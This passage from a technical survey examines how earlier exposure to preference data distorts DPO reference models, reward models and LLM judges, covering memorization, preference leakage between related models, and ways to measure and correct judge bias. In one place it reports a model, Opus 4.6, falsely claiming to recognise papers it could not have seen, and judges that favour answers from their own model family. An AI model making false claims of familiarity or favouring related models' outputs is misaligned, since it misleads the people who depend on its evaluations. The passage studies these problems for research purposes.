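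The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With about 800 prompts and win rates near 14%, each score has a standard error of roughly one point, so even the larger advantage could easily be due to chance. Standard DPO scored 2.3 points higher on the second half than on the first, although the split was random. Still, the experiment suggests that exposure to the same pairs did no serious harm when the developer knew about it and tuned the training accordingly.

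### Stronger and more compatible reference models

A reference model that has already been through preference training is usually also a better model, which makes the effect of exposure hard to isolate. Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference model matters in general. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, using either the starting model itself or a stronger model as the reference. These are the best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores across several values of β:

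| Policy | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 was by far the strongest of these models, but it was a worse reference for the Mistral policy than that policy's own starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model has to be compatible with the policy, perhaps by having a similar architecture or pre-training data. The Mistral policy did best with another Mistral-based model, and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. Two policies are too few to establish that compatibility is necessary.

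The choice of reference model changed the Mistral policy's score by almost 5 points, far more than exposure did in the split UltraFeedback experiment. The training data of the two stronger models is not public, so some of that difference might also come from exposure. A developer who switches to a new reference model and sees better results can't tell whether the improvement comes from the model's capability, its compatibility or its earlier exposure to the data.

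Liu and colleagues also ran a test much like Pre-DPO. They used the best DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference and retrained the original policy on the same dataset. The best of five runs with different values of β scored 16.75, compared with 16.24 for the reference model itself. The other four scored between 14.80 and 15.20.

Yuan and colleagues saw a larger benefit from using a reference model already aligned with SimPO. Replacing it with the ordinary reference model lowered HyPO's average AlpacaEval 2 score on two Llama models by 4.1 points. The aligned model had probably trained on the same preference data, but it was also stronger overall, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

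### Hidden exposure is different

The favourable results come from reference models that learned the labels. Training a reference model with DPO on the pairs raises its log-ratio in favour of the chosen response, so its offsets mostly agree with the data. Hidden exposure often involves text without labels. If the reference model saw one of the responses on a web page or in a fine-tuning set, the direction of the offset depends on which response it saw. Exposure to rejected responses would reduce the weight of the pairs the policy most needs to learn from.

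Hidden exposure can also be uneven. Suppose a separate reference model has seen the chosen responses in a quarter of the pairs, and those pairs start with a weight of 0.75 while the others start at 0.5. The exposed quarter then receives a third of the total weight. If it comes mostly from one popular source, such as mathematics questions, the policy initially learns more from that source than the developer intended.

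A reference model deliberately trained on the preference data can memorize wrong labels. It then favors the wrong response in those pairs, which gives them more weight in the next run. Pre-DPO should reduce the weight of mislabeled pairs that the first run failed to fit, but it would increase the weight of those the first run memorized. A single pass over the data makes memorization less likely.

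A developer who uses a separate reference model can calculate every pair's starting weight before training, since this only requires scoring each response with both models. A weight near 0 means the pair would have unusually little influence at the start of training, and a weight near 1 means it would have unusually much. The calculation can't show whether exposure caused an extreme weight, because two models can disagree about a response for many other reasons, but it is still useful because an extreme weight affects training whatever its cause.

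### What exposure does to a KL penalty

For a single response y, the KL-penalised objective gives the policy a total reward of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

With β at 0.1, if exposure adds 11 nats to the reference model's log-probability for y, the penalty on y falls by 1.1, which has the same effect as raising the reward for y by 1.1. The same 11 nats lowered the implicit reward in the earlier example because the policy was fixed, whereas here the reward is fixed and the policy can assign more probability to the familiar response.

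For text that the reference model saw once, this rarely matters directly. At an average log-probability of −1.2 per token, a 500-token response has a total log-probability of −600. Adding 11 nats makes the response about 60,000 times more probable, but the policy will still almost never write it. DPO doesn't have this limitation, because it trains on the stored responses whether or not the policy would write them.

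The penalty matters much more when the reference model can recite a response. Rearranging the reward formula behind DPO gives the best policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with a memorized response half of the time, and that response scores 0.3 higher than every alternative. With β at 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the best policy recites it 95% of the time. If an unexposed reference model wrote that response once in a million attempts, the best policy would write it only about 20 times in a million. A low KL divergence from the exposed reference model doesn't show that the policy is producing original answers, because a policy that always recites the memorized response is only 0.69 nats away.

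Using the same preferences in two successive stages weakens the penalty in another way. Suppose the first stage starts from a reference model π₀ and reaches the best solution for reward r with penalty β₁. If a second stage uses the result as its reference model, with the same reward and penalty β₂, its best solution is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) · (1/β₁ + 1/β₂) )

Two stages with β at 0.1 give the same outcome as a single stage with β at 0.05. The policy can therefore move further from π₀ than it could in one stage at 0.1, and the KL divergence in the second stage measures only the distance from the newer reference model.

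This may be one reason why exposed reference models tend to need a larger β. Pan and colleagues found that the best β for Pre-DPO was generally higher than for standard DPO, for example 0.2 instead of 0.005 for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B base model. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, the first run used a β of 0.01 and the best second run used 1.0. By the formula, that second run should barely move beyond its reference model, which fits the small difference between their scores. The formula is only a rough guide, because real training stops before it reaches the best solution. Raising β can compensate for the earlier exposure, but a developer who doesn't know about it may set the penalty too low.

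## Reward models and judges that have seen the pairs they score

A reference model affects how strongly DPO learns from a pair, while a reward model or judge is used to decide which response is better. If the reward model or judge was trained on the pair, it may just reproduce the label it learned, in which case its score is weak evidence about the quality of the responses.

### Measuring what a reward model remembers

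The measure of memorization that Verhoeven and colleagues use, a pair's average probability with training minus its average without, is called counterfactual memorization.

Suppose the scattering answer's average chance of winning is 40% under models that never saw the sky pair and 92% under models that trained on it, so memorization is 0.52. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those averages correspond to the scattering answer scoring 0.4 below the ocean answer without training on the pair and 2.4 above it with training. A developer who looked only at the models trained on the pair would think they could judge the question correctly without having seen it, but the models that never saw it give the wrong answer a higher chance of winning on average.

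Pairs with the same difference can have very different accuracies. A pair that goes from 90% to 95% and one that goes from 10% to 15% both have a memorization of 0.05, although the models usually get the first right and the second wrong with or without training. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analyse the two averages separately.

### What the models memorized

The experiments used two human preference datasets. In PRISM, 1,396 people from 38 countries chatted with language models and rated each response from 1 to 100, and these ratings give about 57,900 pairs. The first responses in each conversation came from a pool of 21 models. In Community, about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States chose the best of four responses, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. Their choices give 137,000 pairs.

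Verhoeven and colleagues based their reward models on Llama 3.2 1B and split the data by user, so each model trained on either all of a person's pairs or none. They made three passes over the pairs to study memorization, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3B model gave strongly correlated results, with slightly more memorization.

To find out what the few strongly memorized pairs had in common, the researchers trained a small network to predict each average from features of the responses and the users, then estimated how much each feature contributed. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community.

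One of the strongest predictors was the margin, or how much more people liked the chosen response than the rejected one. In PRISM, it contributed about three times as much to predictions for trained pairs as to predictions for held-out pairs, and in Community about twice as much. The models became very confident on clear-cut pairs they had trained on, but not on similar pairs that were new. Verhoeven and colleagues call this memorization misallocated, because an ideal reward model would learn a general rule for the obvious cases and memorize only the difficult ones.

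The evidence for this finding has some weaknesses. The PRISM training loss included the users' margins, so training directly pushed the models to separate those pairs more widely. The Community loss did not include margins, but the researchers had to estimate them from prompts that several users had answered. They split the data by user, so a held-out pair from one of these prompts could have appeared in training with another user's label.

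In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which model wrote each response. The reward models learned to prefer the style of the models that users generally liked. This worked on unseen pairs when the usual favourite won, but accuracy dropped sharply when it lost, and the reward models had to memorize those exceptions. They treated length similarly. The most heavily memorized pairs often had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word, contrary to the general rule that longer is better.

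All the responses in Community came from one model, so the reward models could not rely on which model wrote a response. They did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote about similar topics to the other users, in similarly good English, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models had apparently learned something about how the dataset was collected.

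These shortcuts did not transfer well to unseen pairs, where accuracy after three passes was 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community (guessing gives 50% on both). The results are correlational, and they come from models trained with LoRA, which tends to memorize less than full fine-tuning. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test preferences labelled by AI.

### A second pass over the same pairs

Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, reported a much more severe effect. *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of that name, states that reward models memorize so heavily that a second pass over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance", though it gives no figures for the collapse. Cohere therefore trained its reward model in two stages on different data, with one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples followed by about 350,000 high-quality ones.

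Other developers have seen anything from a similar problem to almost none:

| Source | Passes over the pairs | Effect on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *Command A* | Two | Performance collapsed |
| Ouyang and colleagues | More than one | Validation loss clearly worsened |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Three, compared with one | Accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community |
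| *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias | Five | Accuracy did not fall significantly |

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of unseen pairs correctly, with a score difference of 1 on those pairs and −0.5 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.51. If further training multiplies every difference by six, the model still ranks 70% correctly, but its loss rises to 0.92 because it is now much more confident in its wrong rankings. Accuracy does not show this change, which matters when a later stage uses the scores themselves.

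Softer labels can limit this overconfidence. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes updating the labels after each pass with the reward model's predictions, so that the model does not keep training towards complete certainty on pairs it has little evidence about. Cohere also used soft labels, including 0.5 for pairs that people judged to be ties.

### Filtering, labelling and rewarding with an exposed model

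Cohere uses its reward model for filtering data, for evaluation and for training the policy. Exposure to the pairs it scores would affect each use differently.

A reward model that has trained on a preference dataset can be a poor filter for that dataset's labeling errors. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs have the wrong label, and a reward model flags every label it disagrees with. A model that has not seen the pairs and picks the better response 70% of the time flags 700 of the wrong labels and 2,700 of the correct ones. About 21% of its flags are real errors, twice the rate in the dataset. A model that has trained on the pairs and agrees with 95% of the labels, right or wrong, flags 50 wrong labels and 450 correct ones. Only 10% of its flags are real errors, which is no better than picking pairs at random. The exposed model looks more reliable because it agrees with more of the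 labels, but it misses 950 of the 1,000 errors.

Wrong labels are probably harder to memorize than correct ones, so the filter would keep some of its value. The developer can avoid the problem by dividing the data into five parts, training five reward models, each on a different four parts, and scoring every pair with the model that did not train on it. All pairs with the same prompt should go in the same part.

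Relabelling carries the same risk. Cohere relabelled its 4 million lower-quality samples with several reward models. If such models had already trained on the same pairs, they could confidently repeat the original labelling errors, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

During policy training, the reward model scores responses that the policy has just written, so its memory of a particular stored response matters little unless the policy writes something very close to it. The general shortcuts matter more, because a policy can get a higher reward by writing longer answers or by imitating a model whose responses the reward model scores highly. Verhoeven and colleagues did not train policies, so they did not test whether this happens.

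*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) measured what happens to policies over repeated rounds of preference collection and training. With a reward model from a single round, performance collapsed when the policy moved far from its starting point. Further rounds helped, and training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds together worked best. Reusing old pairs is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when the developer adds new ones.

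The effect on evaluation is more obvious, because seen pairs inflate the test score. If a reward model is right on 70% of new pairs but has seen a fifth of the test pairs and gets 98% of those right, it scores 75.6% on the test. The extra 5.6 points would disappear on new prompts. The Skywork models showed no such inflation on RewardBench, but the overlap there was mainly in the prompts.

The table separates what researchers have measured from what follows only by reasoning.

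| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Reward models are more confident on pairs they trained on | Measured on two datasets |
| Extra passes make them worse on unseen pairs | Measured, but the size varies widely |
| An exposed filter misses wrong labels | Inferred |
| An exposed labeller repeats wrong labels | Inferred |
| Policies exploit the shortcuts that a reward model learned from its training pairs | Shortcuts measured in the reward model, effect on the policy inferred |
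| Accuracy on seen test pairs overstates accuracy on new prompts | Inferred from the gap between trained and held-out pairs |

### Judges that trained on the questions

Few experiments have exposed a judge to test items and measured how its verdicts change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It fine-tuned judges on some questions, then gave them new responses to both those questions and unseen ones.

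The experiment used olympiad-style mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by identifying the better model. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct response in both presentation orders, so always choosing the first response did not help. The seen and unseen questions came from the same source and the responses from the same models, so a distribution shift is unlikely to explain any difference in accuracy.

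The experiment covered three base models and three training methods. Nearly all the judges did worse on unseen questions, and the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, had the largest drops. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced smaller drops than the methods that used DPO.

Since the responses were new, the judges could not have been recalling labels for those pairs. They may well have learned the correct answers to the questions and checked the new responses against them. If so, the effect should be weaker for requests for advice or stories, which have no single correct answer, and overlap in the prompts alone can inflate a judge's score on mathematics even if the labelled pairs never leaked.

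Singh and colleagues suggest making use of this by training judges on the questions they will later assess. That makes sense for a fixed set of questions, but the resulting accuracy would be a poor guide to how well the judge performs on other questions.

### Judges that recognise the item

Prompted judges are harder to study because their developers control the training data. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 commercial models review machine-learning papers and checked whether they remembered papers whose outcomes were already public. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 such papers from ICLR 2026 by title alone. It named a first author for 27 of those, all correctly, and recognised none of 20 invented titles.

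This memory did not make Opus 5.5 more generous. In reviews of 39 papers from the same conference, it mentioned recognising 14 and accepted five of those, the number predicted by its acceptance rate on similar papers. An older version, Opus 4.6, claimed to recognise 11 of the 39 and accepted all 11, when about five acceptances would have been expected. Conference reviewers had rejected three of those 11 papers, and a fourth had been withdrawn by its authors.

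In separate memory tests, Guo found no sign that the older model remembered any of the 39 papers, which weakens the case that exposure biased it. Opus 4.6 also claimed to recognise 19 newer submissions, but those claims were almost certainly false because all 19 first appeared online at least three months after its release. The model may claim familiarity with papers it already rates highly, which would explain the acceptances without any exposure. A judge's claim to have seen an item is therefore poor evidence that it has.

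Guo's comparison is observational, because nobody chose at random which papers the models had seen. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a controlled test of a different kind of exposure, in which the judge's prompt contained labelled examples. The judge accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, it accepted far more answers, which raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points. Examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect. Labels in a prompt can thus shift a judge's verdicts on items it has never seen, but the experiment did not test whether labels in training data do the same.

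Researchers who use language models to judge search results have known about the problem for years. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) reports that in early tests the model could not reproduce a public collection's documents or labels better than chance. *LLMJudge* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) still listed the effect of leaked data on a judge's labels as an open question. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reduces the risk by rewriting passages so that the model is unlikely to have seen them, but leaves a rigorous audit to future work.

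### Why agreement does not show exposure

Suppose a judge agrees with 80% of a dataset's labels. It may be a good judge that has never seen the data. It could also be a weaker judge that agrees with 70% of unseen labels but has memorized a third of the dataset, since

⅓ × 100% + ⅔ × 70% = 80%

The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a larger sample would measure it more precisely without distinguishing them. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that two models may agree because they reason independently, because they saw the same leaked data, or because their training had a common source. It examines the structure of their errors instead of their agreement rate.

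Comparing the judge's agreement on two datasets doesn't solve the problem, because their labellers may have had different standards. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. If the two groups had rated different datasets, an auditor could easily have mistaken that gap for evidence that the judge had seen the experts' labels.

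Familiarity with the task format can have a similar effect. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that four fine-tuned judges did best on the kind of test they were trained for, such as choosing between two responses or grading one, and much worse on the others.

An older judge released before the dataset is a useful control, but it isn't enough by itself because judgments can change between models for reasons other than exposure to the data. On 183 submissions still under review, the share of papers accepted fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5, though neither model could have seen the decisions. An auditor should therefore also compare both judges on similar pairs that neither has seen. Suppose the new judge agrees with 80% of the suspect labels and 74% of the unseen ones, while the old judge agrees with 72% and 70%. The new judge improves by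 8 points on the suspect pairs and 4 on the unseen pairs, so only the 4-point difference is suspicious.

Wrong labels are more revealing because a competent judge should disagree with them. A judge that repeatedly agrees with them may have learned them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used errors in a benchmark on the meanings of words in context to check whether models were repeating its published labels. Lexicographers reviewed 363 items that a panel of models had helped to flag and corrected 211. The paper treats the models' agreement with the lexicographers as evidence, though not proof, of competence. For preference data, the test works only where the error is clear, because reasonable people disagree on many pairs.

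### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained a judge on randomly chosen preference pairs with their labels and then measured its verdicts on those same pairs. *Data Contamination* (2022) used a design that could be adapted for this, on an earlier generation of models. It mixed labelled test examples into a model's pre-training data, fine-tuned the model on the task, and compared its accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on others drawn at random from the same source. It also separately tested whether the model could recall the labels before fine-tuning, since a model may memorize a label without using it.

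For a judge, the experimenter could randomly divide new human-labelled pairs into four groups. They would train the judge on the first group with the correct labels, the second with the labels swapped, and the third with both responses but no labels, and hold out the fourth. The third group would show whether seeing the text without labels changes the judge's verdicts. The swapped labels would separate recall from competence, because only a judge that had learned them should agree with them more often than an unexposed judge does.

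Such an experiment would not need much data. If the judge normally picks the better response in 70% of pairs and exposure to a correct label raises this to 75%, about 1,000 pairs per group give an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If exposure to swapped labels lowers its accuracy to 65%, comparing the correct-label and swapped-label groups directly takes only about 260 pairs in each.

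## Judges related to the model that wrote the data

A judge can unfairly favour a model even if the judge has seen none of the prompts, responses or labels involved. Developers often use a strong language model to write training data for a smaller one, called the student, and then use the same strong model or a close relative to judge the student's answers. The student learns to write like the model that generated its data, and the judge may rate that style too highly. A membership test can't detect this problem because the judge never trained on the student's answers, which were written after the judge was finished.

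Li and colleagues define preference leakage as the inflation of a student model's scores caused by the judge's relationship to the generator, the model that wrote the student's training data. The judge and generator can be the same model, be different models in one family (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo), or be linked by inheritance, where one is a fine-tuned version of the other or was trained on its output.

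### A score for preference leakage

The score needs two generators, A and B. Each writes data for one student, a or b, and both students start from the same base model. Both generators then judge the students' answers against each other. Let W(a, B) be the share of comparisons that student a wins when B is the judge, and let m_a be the average of W(a, A) and W(a, B). Then

leakage score = ½ · [ (W(a, A) − m_a) / m_a + (W(b, B) − m_b) / m_b ]

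Suppose student a wins 62% of comparisons under judge A and 46% under judge B, with no ties. Student b therefore wins 38% under A and 54% under B. The averages are 54% for a and 46% for b, so

leakage score = ½ · [ 8/54 + 8/46 ] ≈ 16%

When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is almost exactly the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 62 − 46 = 16 points. The same gap produces a higher score when one student wins much more often than the other. If student a won 90% under A and 74% under B, the gap would still be 16 points, but the score would be 27%.

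The score also can't show which judge is biased, or whether both are biased in the same direction. If both judges gave student A 62% of the wins, the score would be zero even if people would have split the wins evenly.

### Three generators judge each other's students

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's output. The test prompts came from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with 500 questions. They later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the leakage score averaged over both benchmarks.

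| The two generators, which also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 showed almost no leakage. This could be because neither judge favoured its own student in this contest or because both favoured the same student, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

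Li and colleagues compared the three relations using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. To test inheritance, they had those students write the training data for a second generation of students, and GPT-4o and Gemini then judged the second generation.

| Relation between generator and judge | Judges | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts as the first generation | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
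| Inheritance, different prompts | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

The inheritance result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on documentation, because the bias was nearly as large even though the second-generation students never trained on anything GPT-4o or Gemini wrote. The small difference between the two inheritance rows probably means little, since rewording the judging prompt alone moved one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. The low score in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges, because random verdicts move every win rate towards 50% and shrink the gap.

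The training method also seemed to matter. The score was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% with DPO, and −2.7% with four examples in an untuned model's prompt. But in the DPO experiment, the generators only chose between two sampled responses, whereas for supervised fine-tuning they wrote the responses that the students imitated. The 5.2% therefore applies best to datasets in which the judge supplied the labels, like the part of Olmo 3's preference data where GPT-4.1 picked the winners. It is a poor guide to DPO on chosen responses that the judge or a related model wrote.

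When Li and colleagues replaced part of the 30,000 examples with human-written text or other models' responses, the bias score fell roughly in line with the share of examples the generator had written. They found no share below which the bias disappeared.

### What the student picks up

One possible explanation is that judges recognise their students' responses. Li and colleagues tested this by showing each judge a response and asking whether its own student had written it. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When choosing between two responses, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and LLaMA 30%. None of the judges could reliably identify its own student, though LLaMA's result is so far below chance that it may have distinguished the responses but attributed them to the wrong students.

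The students' answers did differ detectably. A small classifier based on BERT, an older language model, identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Judges could be responding to such differences without being able to tell which student wrote a response.

To find out which differences matter, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the responses to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

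| Feature removed | GPT-4o and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style, such as tone and rhythm | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style or format nearly halved the bias for the first pair of judges and lowered it by over a fifth for the second. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, because any rewriting by Qwen makes the students' answers more alike. Li and colleagues did not test a rewrite that left all three features in place.

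The smallest students in a family usually had higher scores than the largest. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the score was 35.4% for Qwen 2.5 3B and 27.9% for the 14B version. Memorization, by contrast, usually increases with model size. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as its format, but they did not test this.

### Contamination or ordinary judge bias?

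Judges also favour models from their own family when nobody has deliberately trained those models on the judge's data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from all four. The judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each judge supported its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by margins ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

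A test for bias should compare different judges on the same family's answers, as the leakage score does. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with answer quality. Measured the second way, the Qwen judge seemed strongly biased (16.0 points) and the Yi judge unbiased (−0.4), mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the correct comparison, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

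Judges were also more familiar with same-family answers, giving each token about twice the probability, on average, that they gave a token of another family's answer. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this in a regression, the family bias shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, since judges may also find good answers easier to predict. But it suggests how leakage could work, because fine-tuning a student on a judge's text should make the student's answers more probable under that judge. Li and colleagues did not measure those probabilities.

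Preference leakage is therefore probably an ordinary judge bias that a student benefits from because of its training. As with contamination, the choice of training data inflates a test score. But removing every test item from the training data would leave the bias in place, while switching to an unrelated judge could reduce it.

Human labels can show how much of a student's score is bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected nine models' answers to 596 prompts and had three people rate each answer. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

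judge's score = judge's baseline + β · human score + γ · [own answer] + λ · [same family]

Each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. The baseline accounts for how lenient the judge is overall, and the human score accounts for the quality of the answer. γ and λ then measure the judge's bias towards its own answers and towards those of related models. Both were positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than their quality warranted.

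An auditor could extend this approach to detect leakage by testing a student model against the same opponent before and after it trains on the judge's data.

| | Win rate, human raters | Win rate, related judge | Judge's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47% | 50% | 3 points |
| After training | 54% | 65% | 11 points |

The student improves by 15 points according to the judge, but people see only 7 points of real improvement, so the other 8 come from leakage. The 3-point excess before training is bias the judge already had towards this student.

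Li and colleagues had three annotators compare trained student models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the annotators' majority verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. This order is tentative, because with 100 questions each human win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. They also compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with those on LMArena, which uses people's votes. Three Vicuna models, which had learned from GPT models' output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. This is weak evidence, because three related models could move by one place for many reasons.

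The type of question should affect how many human labels an auditor needs. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and more on programming and writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for self-preference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, but judges in general showed comparatively little bias on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

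### Correcting a biased judge

Li and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the bias of GPT-4, using pairs of responses that people had already compared. They measured the result with a quantity called error bias:

error bias = (share of the other model's wins that the judge awards to the favoured model) − (share of the favoured model's wins that the judge awards to the other)

Here a "win" means that people preferred the response. Suppose people prefer the other model's response in 100 pairs, and the judge wrongly picks the favoured model's response in 30 of them. In another 100 pairs, people prefer the favoured model's response, and the judge wrongly picks the other model's in 12. The error bias is 30% minus 12%, or 18 percentage points.

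| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts or responses | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration: one fixed correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration: a correction that depends on the comparison | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration uses a held-out set of comparisons to estimate the judge's bias in similar cases, then adjusts the new verdict by that amount. It was the only method that made a large difference, but it needs suitable held-out data for each kind of comparison, and Li and colleagues call the results preliminary.

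The test may not have measured leakage. In the main text, Li and colleagues describe pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. In the appendix, they add that the other response came from GPT-4 itself. In that case, the favoured model would be GPT-4, and the measure would mostly reflect the judge's preference for its own writing. Error bias can also be positive for a fair judge if the favoured model loses mainly in close contests, because the judge will make more mistakes on those pairs.

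### Finding dependent judges from their errors

Switching to an unrelated judge requires knowing which models are related, and developers rarely disclose enough to establish that. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* estimates dependence from the errors that models share on questions with known answers. Its first measure, the Behavioral Entanglement Index, is the average over all questions of

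a · ( [both wrong] − p₁ · p₂ )

The easiness a is the share of the other models that answered correctly. The bracket is 1 if both models were wrong and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are each model's estimated chance of failing a question of that difficulty. Suppose 90% of other models solve a question and each of the two has a 10% chance of failing it. If both fail, the question contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89. If instead 20% of other models solve the question and each of the two has an 80% chance of failing it, a shared failure contributes only 0.07.

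The second measure, Cumulative Information Gain, tests whether the two models choose the same wrong option more often than that option's general popularity would explain. It is useful for multiple-choice exams but not for preference pairs, because a pair has only one wrong option. Two mistaken judges always choose the same one, so the measure is always zero. The first measure could work on preference pairs if they have trustworthy human labels.

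The experiment covered 18 models from six families, three of which also served as judges. The judges' approval was less reliable for models whose errors resembled their own. Two measures of dependence had rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 with the judges' excess approval, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary correlation of errors. Both measures also predicted excess approval on a separate set of mathematics problems, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.46. The method can't show what causes the dependence.

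The framework also uses dependence to set the weight of each judge's vote. This raised the accuracy of the three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges.

Other measurements suggest that choosing judges from different companies doesn't make them independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on labelled preference pairs and converted the average correlation between their errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

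effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21 on RewardBench pairs, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was far more accurate, but its members' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Across the six frontier judges tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was 0.07.

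*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem with nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Measured against the majority of 100 human answers per question, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. If a developer checks for leakage with a panel of other companies' models, the models may therefore agree and still share a bias. Human labels on even a small sample are a safer check.

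### When a related reward model helps

Malik and colleagues found a case where a related judge is an advantage. They used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, and tested the result on nine benchmark tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before this training.

| Reward model built on | Number of models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
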